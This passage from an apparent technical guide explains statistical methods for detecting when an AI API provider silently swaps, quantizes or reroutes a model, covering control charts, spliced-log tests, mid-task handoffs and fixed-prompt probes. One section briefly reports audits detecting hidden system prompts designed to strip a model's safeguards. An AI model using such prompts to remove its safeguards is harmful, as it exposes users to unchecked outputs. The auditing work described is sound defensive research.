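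Statisticians call the resampling a block bootstrap. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses it to set a control limit for strongly autocorrelated data. It chooses the block length by trying longer blocks until the error in reproducing the data's autocorrelation stops falling noticeably. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) compares the block bootstrap with first fitting a time-series model to remove the autocorrelation, which works if the pattern is simple enough. A four-week baseline contains only four separate weekly blocks, so an operator may have to use blocks of two or three days after adjusting for the weekly cycle.

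Replay also handles correlated charts better than the Bonferroni correction does. If cost and steps per session usually rise together, their false alarms often coincide, and replay counts each coinciding pair as one alarm.

But replay can't produce days more extreme than those in the baseline. Suppose an operator sets the limit for a daily Shewhart chart by replaying 28 days of data. If the limit is just below the worst day, the replayed chart gives a false alarm about every 28 days, and if it is just above, the chart never gives one, so no limit produces an average of 410 days between false alarms. Replay works better for EWMAs and CUSUMs, where an alarm can come from an unlucky sequence of ordinary days. For a Shewhart chart, the operator needs a longer baseline or a formula that allows for overdispersion.

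The thresholds also depend on traffic staying similar. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* sets CUSUM limits by simulation for a chosen false-alarm probability. One hospital triggered an alarm after its number of patients rose substantially, and its limit was probably too low for the new volume. An agent's operator should likewise repeat the replay when traffic doubles. Live results also help check the thresholds. If they are set to allow one false alarm a year, the chance of two in the first month is only about 1 in 300, so two alarms that month mean either the thresholds are too low or something has changed.

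### Measuring delay by splicing logs

Replay measures only false alarms. To measure detection, the operator needs data with a swap at a known time, and can create it by joining the logs of two models.

1. Run the current model and a plausible replacement on the same tasks in the same harness, using a test environment where refunds and other actions have no real effect.
2. Build an artificial history from the current model's sessions, as in replay, and pick a random time for the swap after the charts have been running for a while.
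3. From that time on, use the replacement's sessions for whatever tasks come up.
4. Run the monitor with the thresholds already fixed. If it raises an alarm before the swap, count a false alarm and discard the run. Otherwise, record the delay, or record that no alarm came within, say, 30 days.
5. Repeat 1,000 times, and then do the same with a second set of runs from the current model in place of the replacement.

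The final step is a control that swaps a model for itself. If the monitor reports a shift more often than its target false-alarm rate, it is responding to some other difference between the two sets of runs, such as the date or the state of a tool.

The table shows how to report the results. It gives calculated values for the shop's daily Shewhart chart, assuming independent sessions.

| | No swap | Swap to 2.5% | Swap to 3% |
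|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm within 30 days | 7% | 77% | Over 99% |
| Median delay | n/a | 15 days | 3 days |
| 90th-percentile delay | n/a | Over 30 days | 8 days |

The median and 90th percentile have to include the swaps the monitor missed. Leaving them out would make the 2.5% column look much better than it should, because the missed 23% are the slowest cases.

A splicing test covers only the pairs of models that the operator tried, so it makes sense to include a difficult pair, such as two successive versions or a model and its quantized copy, as well as an easy one. A thousand histories spliced from 50 sessions per model contain no more evidence than those sessions do, so the real uncertainty is larger than the smooth results suggest.

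### How detectors performed at Mozilla

Software performance testing offers a comparison in which people have checked the alerts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, regularly tests its software for sudden changes in speed. Its detector compares measurements before and after each code revision and raises an alert if the t-statistic is above 7 and the change is larger than 2%.

*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of these alerts, divided into 3,912 groups. Engineers classed 56.3% of the groups as real and 12.5% as false, and the rest were unresolved. In one case, an engineer spent about four working days investigating a false alert.

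Eleven Mozilla engineers then marked the changes in 174 series of measurements, and the researchers tested 25 detectors and 15 voting schemes against those labels. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that matched a labelled change, recall is the share of labelled changes that the detector found, and F1 combines the two.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's current method | 99.2% | 57.7% | 70.6% |
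| CUSUM, default settings | 16.5% | 52.0% | 22.0% |
| CUSUM, tuned | 37.0% | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Shewhart, default settings | 33.2% | 45.9% | 29.6% |
| Bayesian online detector, tuned | 73.1% | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Agreement of at least three of four offline methods | 86.4% | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| No alarms at all | 100% | 26.8% | 40.7% |

The last row looks odd because the scoring counts the start of every series as a change that every detector finds. It is still a useful reference because, even after tuning, the CUSUM and Shewhart charts scored worse than a detector that never raised an alarm.

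Control charts may still be useful for agents despite these results. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within five measurements of the labelled change, so if a chart needed ten measurements to detect a small shift, its alarm counted as false and the change counted as missed. The offline methods, by contrast, searched each complete series, including the data after the change, and Mozilla's method normally uses 12 measurements from after the revision. The results therefore measure how well a method locates a change afterwards more than how quickly it detects one. They are still a strong reason not to run a CUSUM on real data with default settings.

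The study also shows how far test results can differ from results in daily use. Mozilla's method had 99.2% precision on the labelled series, but 18% of the alert groups that engineers had resolved were false. The two figures use different units, and the labelled series came from Mozilla's two most reliable sets of tests, which probably explains much of the gap. Missed changes were also easy to underestimate, since only 6.8% of alert groups contained an alert that an engineer had added by hand, while the labels suggest that the method missed about four changes in ten.

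Even the labels were uncertain, because for 22% of the 5,781 marked changes, no second engineer agreed with the first. Spliced logs avoid this problem because the operator knows exactly when the swap happened.

Eleven of the 12 practitioners surveyed wanted to prioritise reducing missed alerts, and none chose to deploy a single detector instead of voting. When Mozilla began to integrate a voting system, it required the methods to agree to within one measurement instead of five, because five covered a whole day and could merge two separate slowdowns. Some methods also produced repeated alerts for neighbouring revisions because their p-values were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The same fault had gone unnoticed in the experiments.

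### What to demand of a published or vendor claim

A reader who wants to judge a claim about swap detection should ask for:

- **False alarms per year for the whole monitor.** A false-positive rate per test is not enough. At 0.86 changes a year, only about 1% of the alarms from an hourly test with a 1% false-positive rate would be real.
- **A comparison of an unchanged model with itself**, using the same tasks, code and thresholds. *AgentAssay* lacked one.
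- **The detection rate, median delay and 90th-percentile delay for each pair of models**, with missed swaps included. An average over many pairs can hide a complete failure on similar models.
- **The same tasks and harness before and after the swap.** Otherwise the detector may be responding to a change in the work.
- **Thresholds chosen on separate data.** Besbes and colleagues picked the best settings on the same 174 series that they used for scoring, so their tuned results are probably optimistic.
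- **The number of separate tasks, customers and days in the test**, as well as the number of sessions or simulated runs.
- **Results for the version on sale**, including any code that merges or suppresses alerts.

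## Swaps that affect some requests or happen mid-task

The delays calculated so far are for swaps that affect every session and last indefinitely. Many swaps affect only some requests, end after a few hours or replace the model mid-task, and the usual charts can miss all three kinds.

### The arithmetic of a partial swap

Suppose the shop's provider sends 16% of sessions, the share that Anthropic's routing fault reached in its worst hour, to a model that attempts a forbidden call in 6% of them. The other sessions stay at 2%. The overall rate is

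0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 6% = 2.64%.

The CUSUM designed for 6% adds 1.10 for a session with a forbidden call and subtracts 0.042 for one without. When 2.64% of sessions contain a forbidden call, the average change per session is 0.0264 × 1.10 − 0.9736 × 0.042 = −0.012, so the sum drifts downwards. With a threshold of 9.21, the chart would take about a month on average to raise an alarm, compared with eight hours after a full swap. The sum drifts upwards only if the provider swaps more than about 41% of sessions, which raises the overall rate above 3.65%.

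The operator can redesign the chart for a rate of 2.64%. The average evidence per session is then 0.00095, and detection takes about 9,700 sessions at the same threshold, compared with 0.0267 and 340 sessions for a full swap. That threshold is stricter than necessary, because the redesigned chart would give a false alarm only about once in 34 years. Lowering it to 5.8 gives one false alarm every 410 days and a mean detection delay of about five days. The CUSUM designed for 3% detects the swap in less than six days at the same false-alarm rate, so the operator doesn't need to guess the affected share exactly.

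The delay depends on the affected share in a simple way. If *p*₀ is the old rate, *p*₁ the new model's rate and *s* the affected share, the overall rate rises by δ = *s*(*p*₁ − *p*₀). For a small rise, the evidence per session is roughly δ²/(2*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)), so the delay is roughly

2*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) ln γ / (*s*²(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²).

Halving the share therefore roughly quadruples the delay. The table gives the delay for a CUSUM designed for each overall rate, with a threshold of 9.21.

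| Share of sessions swapped | Overall rate | Sessions until an alarm | Time at 1,000 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 340 | 8 hours |
| 50% | 4% | 1,200 | 28 hours |
| 16% | 2.64% | 9,700 | 10 days |
| 5% | 2.2% | 93,000 | 3 months |
| 1% | 2.04% | 2.3 million | 6 years |
| 0.03% | 2.0012% | 2.5 billion | 6,900 years |

The last row uses Anthropic's estimate, quoted by Willison, of the share of traffic that the hidden limits on Fable 5 would affect. At that share, the new model would add one forbidden-call session every 83 days, a period in which the shop expects about 1,670 such sessions with a standard deviation of 40. Even if the new model attempted a forbidden call in every session, the overall rate would rise only to 2.03%, and the chart would need more than 11 years to detect the change. The four-week baseline is also too imprecise, since its standard error of 0.08 percentage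 points is about 70 times the shift in the last row.

### Splitting and scanning the traffic

Partial swaps are easier to detect when they mostly affect one kind of session. If the 16% of sessions in the example all come from one region, a separate chart for that region needs only 340 of its sessions to detect the swap, and these arrive in about two days. If the operator runs ten such charts, adding ln 10 to each threshold keeps false alarms equally rare, and detection still takes less than three days.

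More generally, suppose one group contains all the affected sessions, and they make up a share *a* of that group. Detection requires a number of sessions from the group proportional to 1/*a*², but the group receives only *s*/*a* of the traffic, so the delay is proportional to 1/(*sa*). If every session in the group is affected, halving the affected share of all traffic, *s*, only doubles the delay.

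It is best to group sessions by the attributes a provider might use to divide its traffic, such as type of task, user, region and cloud platform. Safety classifiers select requests by content, so their effects are easiest to see by task, whereas "sticky" routing faults are easiest to see by user. However, grouping doesn't help if too few sessions are affected. If a swap affected 0.03% of the shop's traffic, there would be one affected session every three days, and collecting 340 would take three years. An operator with many business customers may do better with one chart per customer, since a swap that affects a tiny share of a provider's traffic can affect most of one customer's requests.

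Splitting also helps detect short swaps. Suppose the shop has four regions with 250 sessions a day each, and one region gets the new model for a single day. The expected total that day is 30 forbidden-call sessions, and the daily Shewhart chart, with its alarm at 34, has a 25% chance of detecting the swap. If the operator counts each region separately and sets each region's alarm at 14, false alarms across all four regions stay about as rare, but the chance of detection rises to 64%.

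A scan statistic extends this search to places and times that the operator can't specify in advance. The computer slides windows of several lengths along the log of each region, customer and task type. If a window contains *c* forbidden-call sessions where the baseline predicts *e*, and *c* is larger, its score is

*c* ln(*c*/*e*) − (*c* − *e*).

If the operator expected a count of five in a region and observed 15, the score is 6.5. The scan keeps the highest score, and the window that produced it shows roughly whom the swap affected and when. Among thousands of overlapping windows, one can easily score high by chance, so the operator should set the limit by replaying the whole scan on data without a swap.

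### Looking for a second kind of session

When the affected sessions don't share a known group, the operator can look for them individually. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes the general problem of deciding whether all observations come from one distribution, *F*, or from a mixture, (1 − ε)*F* + ε*G*, where ε is small. In a partial swap, *F* describes the old model's sessions, *G* the new model's, and ε is the affected share.

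Tests that compare whole samples do badly when a swap affects only some requests, because the old model's sessions dominate both samples. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed a large Llama model's answers with those of its quantized copy and applied a test that compares distributions of text. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test detected the mixture only about 5% of the time, which was also its false-positive rate.

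In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) count unusual answers instead. They run the advertised open-weight model on their own hardware and use it to score how surprising each of the provider's answers is, in standard deviations. An honest provider may use a different temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words), which shifts all the scores together, so they first find the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. They then count the answers that still score above 3 and compare the count with a limit based on the advertised model's answers under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

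With 200 requests and 10% of the answers from another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Two whole-sample tests, which the researchers tried only on short answers, detected no substitutions. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the method detected at most 7% of substitutions in long answers. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check Claude or GPT models.

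An operator without the weights can apply the same idea to telemetry by measuring how far each session lies from the baseline, after adjusting for its task. Suppose 0.1% of the old model's sessions and 20% of the new model's lie beyond some limit. If the provider swaps 1% of sessions, the share beyond the limit triples to 0.3%. A CUSUM of that share would detect the swap after about 7,200 sessions, or a week, whereas tracking the overall rate of forbidden calls would take six years. This works because the old model crosses the limit so rarely that a few extra cases are noticeable.

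The best limit depends on the new model, which the operator doesn't know. Donoho and Jin's higher criticism, from *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), avoids choosing one. Each session gets a p-value, the share of baseline sessions at least as unusual. Without a swap, about ten of 1,000 sessions should have a p-value below 1%, so 20 would be an excess of 3.2 standard deviations. The method calculates this excess at many cut-offs and takes the largest.

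Unusual sessions can come from a new kind of task as well as from a second model, so the operator should read some and check whether they share a customer, region or hour. The operator can also plot a histogram of a measure such as steps per session. Two separate peaks within one type of task suggest two kinds of behaviour, but they aren't evidence of a new swap if the baseline already had the same peaks.

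### Brief and recurring swaps

Suppose the provider uses the new model only during one busy hour each evening, when the shop has 100 sessions. The CUSUM designed for 6% rises by an average of 2.7 in that hour, less than a third of its threshold of 9.21. The day's other 900 sessions would subtract 17 on average, so the sum is usually back near zero long before the next evening. Because almost nothing carries over from one evening to the next, the chart raises an alarm only when chance makes a single evening unusually bad.

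A separate CUSUM for the busy hour solves this. It carries its sum from one evening to the next, skips the sessions in between, and detects the swap in three or four evenings. An operator who doesn't know which hours to check can group several weeks of sessions by hour and compare each hour with the same hour in the baseline. Cai and colleagues list load balancing among the reasons a provider might reroute requests. Anthropic stated in its 2025 postmortem, as quoted by Willison, that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

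Swaps that happen once and end quickly need a different measure of success. In *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022) argue that when a late alarm is useless, a detector should maximise the chance of an alarm before the change ends, rather than minimise the average delay. They also limit the chance of a false alarm in any stretch of a given length. This approach suits an agent that can make payments, though an operator who only wants to find and correct bad refunds can still use a late alarm.

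They compared the ordinary CUSUM with charts that discard older data. A finite moving average adds up the evidence from a fixed number of recent observations, and they recommend setting that number to the length of the shortest change worth detecting. A window-limited CUSUM considers all possible starting points for the change up to a maximum age, which they set to the length of the longest expected change.

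In their simulations, the mean rose by one standard deviation for five to ten observations, and each chart had about a 1% chance of a false alarm in any ten observations. The ordinary CUSUM detected 37% of the changes, the window-limited version 40% and a modified moving average 42%. When changes lasted seven to 15 observations, with the same false-alarm chance in any 15, all three detected 57% or 58%. The choice of chart mattered less than how long the change lasted. Raising the false-alarm chance to 10% increased the ordinary CUSUM's detection of the shorter changes from 37% to 74%.

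*Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) also describes moving sums as an obvious choice for detecting signals that end. A fault may also move between servers, affecting each region only briefly. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reviews methods for detecting anomalies that move through a network. These methods combine evidence from all the monitored points because no single point stays affected for long.

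### When another model takes over a conversation

So far, each session has had one model. If a provider instead routes each model request independently and sends 16% of them to the new model, 1 − 0.84¹⁰ = 83% of ten-request sessions contain at least one answer from the new model. Most of these sessions also contain answers from the old one, so each model has to continue work that the other began.

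Some handoffs are deliberate. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Claude's apps rerun a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 on an Opus model when a safety check blocks it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document that an agent opens can trigger a handoff. The apps label the answer with the new model's name. In the API, automatic switching is off unless the operator configures it.

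*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, March 2026) measured what happens when one model takes over another's conversation. The researchers tested every ordered pair of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. The first model wrote every answer except the last, and the second wrote the last. They compared that last answer with the one the second model gave when it had written all the earlier answers too.

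Each CoQA conversation in the study had ten questions about a passage of text. The handoff significantly changed the final score in 16 of 72 pairs, compared with about four expected by chance. The largest changes were around four points in either direction on a 100-point scale of word overlap. The passage was still available to the second model, so missing information can't explain the declines. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes stays consistent with its predecessor's answers instead of checking the passage again.

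Multi-IF adds new instructions in each of three turns, and an answer passes only if it follows all of them. Of the 72 pairs, 18 changed significantly, with effects from −8 to +13 percentage points. The effect depended on the direction of the swap. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 7.6 points less often when it took over from GPT-5 nano than when it worked alone, but GPT-5 nano passed 9.6 points more often when it took over from Haiku.

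The score after a switch can also fall outside the range of the two models' separate scores. Alone, Qwen 2.5 72B passed 34% of the Multi-IF conversations and GPT-5 nano passed 33%, but GPT-5 nano passed 46% when it took over from Qwen. A simple statistical model, with one number for each first model's influence and another for each second model's susceptibility, explained 70% of the variation between pairs on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. An operator could use this approach to estimate the risk of many handoffs without testing every pair. Every switch came before the final answer, so the study doesn't show whether timing matters.

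### Coding agents that change models partway

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, August 2026) tested the direction and timing of handoffs between models in agents. The study used 500 software-repair tasks and two pairs of models, each with a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one. Each handoff came at one of seven points, from very early to the median length of the first model's own runs on tasks of similar difficulty. The study also varied how the history was passed on, for a total of 58,000 runs.

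The table gives averages for handoffs in which the second model received the full history and no notice of the change, as would happen in a silent swap. The averages include only tasks still running at the switch, so the result for a model working alone differs between rows.

| Handoff | First model alone | Second model alone | With the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% solved, $0.40 | 79.2%, $0.72 | 69.2%, $1.61 |
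| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 65.6%, $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7%, $0.06 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 85.8%, $0.47 | 63.6%, $0.05 | 81.0%, $0.41 |

Every success rate with a mid-task switch was between those of the two models alone. In both families, the stronger model recovered less than half of the gap in success rate after taking over. Runs that switched from Haiku to Opus cost more than twice as much as runs with Opus alone, largely because Opus had to process Haiku's long history at every step.

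Later switches to the stronger model generally recovered less of the gap than early ones. The share recovered fell from 57% to 39% for Claude and from 44% to 30% for GPT. When the switch was to the weaker model, making it later raised the share from 35% to 61% for Claude but made little difference for GPT (81% for early switches and 77% for later ones).

Ganz and colleagues also ran a test that kept the first model's file changes but deleted its history. Without that history, the stronger models solved more tasks and the weaker ones fewer, so the inherited text itself affected the outcome. Telling Opus that another model had done the earlier work raised its success rate by only about one point.

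The pattern depends on the task. In conversations where the requirements emerged gradually, switching from Haiku to Opus recovered 86% of the gap, and on difficult web searches, switching from Luna to Sol recovered 96%. Each configuration ran only once per task, so the study doesn't measure how much results vary between runs of the same handoff.

### Behaviour that matches neither model

These results complicate the search for a mixture of two kinds of session. No mixture of complete Haiku sessions at $0.40 and complete Opus sessions at $0.72 can average $1.61. But an operator who had accurate baselines for both models and looked only at the 69% success rate might take it as a sign that the provider had sent about half of all sessions to Opus.

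Comparing several measures can therefore help distinguish a partial swap from handoffs. If the provider swaps a share *s* of whole sessions at random, the average of every measure moves the same fraction *s* of the way from the old model's baseline to the new one's. In the switch from Luna to Sol, the success rate moved 35% of the way but the cost moved 73%. On similar tasks, a gap that large suggests handoffs or a third model, provided chance can't explain it.

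If the operator logs the model name for every request, they can separate out the sessions that used both models and, as Khraishi and colleagues recommend, examine the first steps after each switch. Neither model's baseline should include these sessions. If mid-session switches are common enough to need their own baseline, the operator can create them in a test environment and record results separately for each direction and for early and late switches.

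## Detecting a model change with fixed test prompts

Charts of live traffic can never fully separate the effects of a new model from those of new tasks. A probe, a fixed test prompt that the operator sends repeatedly, avoids this problem because its input stays the same. If the shop sends the same made-up refund request every day, a surge in real refunds after Christmas can't change the answer. Sending the probe straight to the endpoint also bypasses the harness and the tools, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the provider's side. Probe results can still be hard to interpret, because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

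### Why identical requests get different answers

For each token it writes, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the server gives that token the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

and then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. *T* is the temperature. The lower it is, the more the highest-scoring token dominates, and at a temperature of zero the server should always pick that token.

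Answers still vary at temperature zero because the scores vary. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a graphics processor (GPU) gives bit-for-bit identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication, as the AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. But a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company concludes that the main cause is the constantly changing load on the server, which changes the batch size. The answer an operator receives can therefore depend on how many other customers are sending requests.

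According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines got 80 different answers from 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of zero. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change increased the time for a speed test from 26 seconds to 42, which may discourage providers from adopting it. Hardware also adds variation, because a provider may send successive requests to different GPUs.

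Comparing today's answer with yesterday's therefore proves little. A useful test has to compare many answers, or the probabilities behind them.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with each token of the answer. Log-probability tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, uses these numbers and ignores which token the server happened to pick. It works as follows:

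1. Send the prompt "x", a single letter, and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. Repeat this *N* times (ten in the laboratory tests).
2. Collect another *N* responses later.
3. List every token that appears in either set. If a response omits one, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set, and call the two averages *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. For *n* tokens, the test statistic is *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
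5. Shuffle the 2*N* responses into two random groups, recalculate *S*, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the real value.

Suppose the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.4 and −3.3. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so *S* is 0.2. If the shuffled values rarely exceed 0.05, an *S* of 0.2 is strong evidence of a change.

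The shuffling, called a permutation test, requires no assumptions about the shape of the variation, but it assumes that the responses are interchangeable if nothing has changed. Ten requests sent in the same second may all go to one GPU under one load, and their responses would then be more alike than those from ten requests spread over a day, so spreading the requests out is safer. An hourly test that gives one false alarm a year needs a p-value threshold of about 0.01%, which takes at least 10,000 shuffles to measure.

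To test how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered copies of each. Some copies were trained further for up to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others had some weights deleted or a little random noise added to every weight. The benchmark measures each method by its AUC, the chance that the method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one.

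Log-probability tracking, which uses a one-token probe, scored 0.915. A test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and a comparison of whole answers scored 0.670. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error, but the algebra test would cost $332 a year to run on GPT-4.1, compared with $0.14 for the probe. The probe was also more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas about 6% had to be deleted for the algebra test to detect the change reliably, and about half for the comparison of answers. All three methods were less effective at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, because one step of it changed the model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

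The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. Ten responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is still negligible.

A more serious limitation is that many providers don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter (23%). Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for 20 tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which made each probe more expensive.

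### How often live endpoints changed

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The changes affected 29 of the 189 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 were on open-weight models, so providers evidently can change how they serve a model even when its weights are open. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no changes, but GPT-4o changed once on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

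These figures leave out small changes, because the 12-standard-deviation rule described earlier also required *S* to be above 1.0. A value of 1.0 means the probability of a typical listed token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, far more than the changes the method detected in the laboratory. The strict rule was reasonable because 42.8 years of hourly tests amount to about 375,000 comparisons, in which normally distributed noise would have crossed a three-standard-deviation limit about 500 times.

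An operator with one endpoint can be less strict. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying a CUSUM, which adds up small changes over time. The operator could feed it the distance between each day's responses and a fixed reference set.

The higher rate in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, is based on only eight changes, so the true rate could be from about 1.0 to 4.7. The survey also covered mostly cheap endpoints and used a different rule, so it doesn't show that changes have become more frequent.

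### Prompts on the border between two answers

For providers that return only text, the same paper introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

Suppose two tokens tie, and a small change to the model raises one of their scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of that token rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the difference reaches three standard errors only after about 360,000 requests. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of requests is enough. But if one token had led by a full point, the server would pick it practically every time at this lower temperature, both before and after the change, and no feasible number of requests would reveal the change.

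The paper proves this in general. For a small change to the model, let Δ*z*ᵢ be the shift in the score of token *i*. How easily the best possible test can detect the change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR² = Var(Δ*z*) / *T*²,

where the variance weights each token by its probability. With two tied tokens, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between their shifts, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. With a single winner, the variance shrinks faster than *T*² and the ratio falls to zero.

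Exact ties between scores should be almost impossible, but limited numerical precision rounds some close scores to the same value. Variation between batches, which makes ordinary comparisons harder, helps here by making the outcome of other near-ties random. To find border inputs, the operator sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The operator then samples 50 answers to each border input as a reference.

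In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in the reference or the new sample but not in both. With *k* equally likely tokens, *n*₁ reference answers and *n*₂ new ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most

*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂.

For two tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, that is 25%, because three coin flips come out the same a quarter of the time. Twelve new answers would reduce it to 0.05%. The test is very unlikely to miss a change that breaks the tie, since it would do so only if all 50 reference answers had been the token that survived. If the change leaves the tie intact, this prompt can't reveal it, so it helps to use several prompts.

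B3IT takes three answers to each of five prompts and averages the differences between each token's new share and its reference share. If two tokens are equally likely on every prompt, each prompt's three answers would all match by chance in only one of 1,024 tests. The live survey also required a shift to last at least four days, which practically rules out such accidents but excludes brief swaps.

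On a larger version of TinyChange, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 at $2.2 a year and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT costs more than log-probability tracking mostly because it sends 15 requests an hour instead of one.

With 1,000 candidate prompts, the search found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts and paying for some reasoning tokens raised this to 78%. The method couldn't work on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Border inputs were correlated across providers serving the same model but hardly at all across different models, so the operator has to search again after every confirmed swap. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids repeated searches by using one fixed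 set of ordinary-language prompts for all endpoints, and adds up the evidence over time much like the betting charts described earlier.

Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, reports that many providers' endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, a difference that remains unexplained. The operator should therefore use the same temperature for the reference and every later test.

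### Comparing whole answers

An older approach compares the text of complete answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses two-sample tests, whose null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. Its main test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they match. It then adds the average similarity within the first set to the average within the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is close to zero if both sets come from one model. The p-value comes from a permutation test.

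The second set can come from the same endpoint a month earlier or from another provider. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One service's supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the samples compared.

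Quantized copies are hard to detect from text. Cai and colleagues found that the equality test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the copy. The classifiers they trained to tell original models from quantized ones were right around 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers can distinguish different models about 98% of the time. Asking a model for its name doesn't help much either, because the answer usually identifies only its family and developer, and a hidden system prompt can make it give another name.

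An operator who can run the advertised open-weight model locally has a better option. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary user questions once to the provider and 100 times to their own copy. They score each answer by how far down its words fall in the local model's ranking of likely tokens, then rank the provider's answer among the 100 local ones. All ranks are equally likely if the models are the same, but they bunch towards one end if the provider's answers consistently use less likely words than the local ones.

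Zhu and colleagues varied the share of swapped answers from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies of three models, and 86% to 90% for hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards. It was 5% for 8-bit copies of two of the models, the same as the test's false-positive rate.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the maximum mean discrepancy test can raise false alarms. It flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service in every trial, while the rank-based test rarely did. The service had left out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the discrepancy test flagged the service in 21% of trials. It also reported a difference in 8% to 14% of trials, instead of the intended 5%, when the same weights ran on a different type of GPU.

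### A test that tolerates small changes

Most operators care whether a model has become ruder, less accurate or more willing to break a rule, not whether its first token has become slightly less likely. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) test for these behavioural changes directly and let the operator choose how much change to accept.

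Each prompt goes to the baseline model and the current one, and a scoring tool rates both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Let *b* be the score of the baseline answer and *b*′ the score of the current one. As in the betting charts described earlier, a gambler's money measures the evidence. The gambler starts with one pound, and after each prompt the test multiplies the money by
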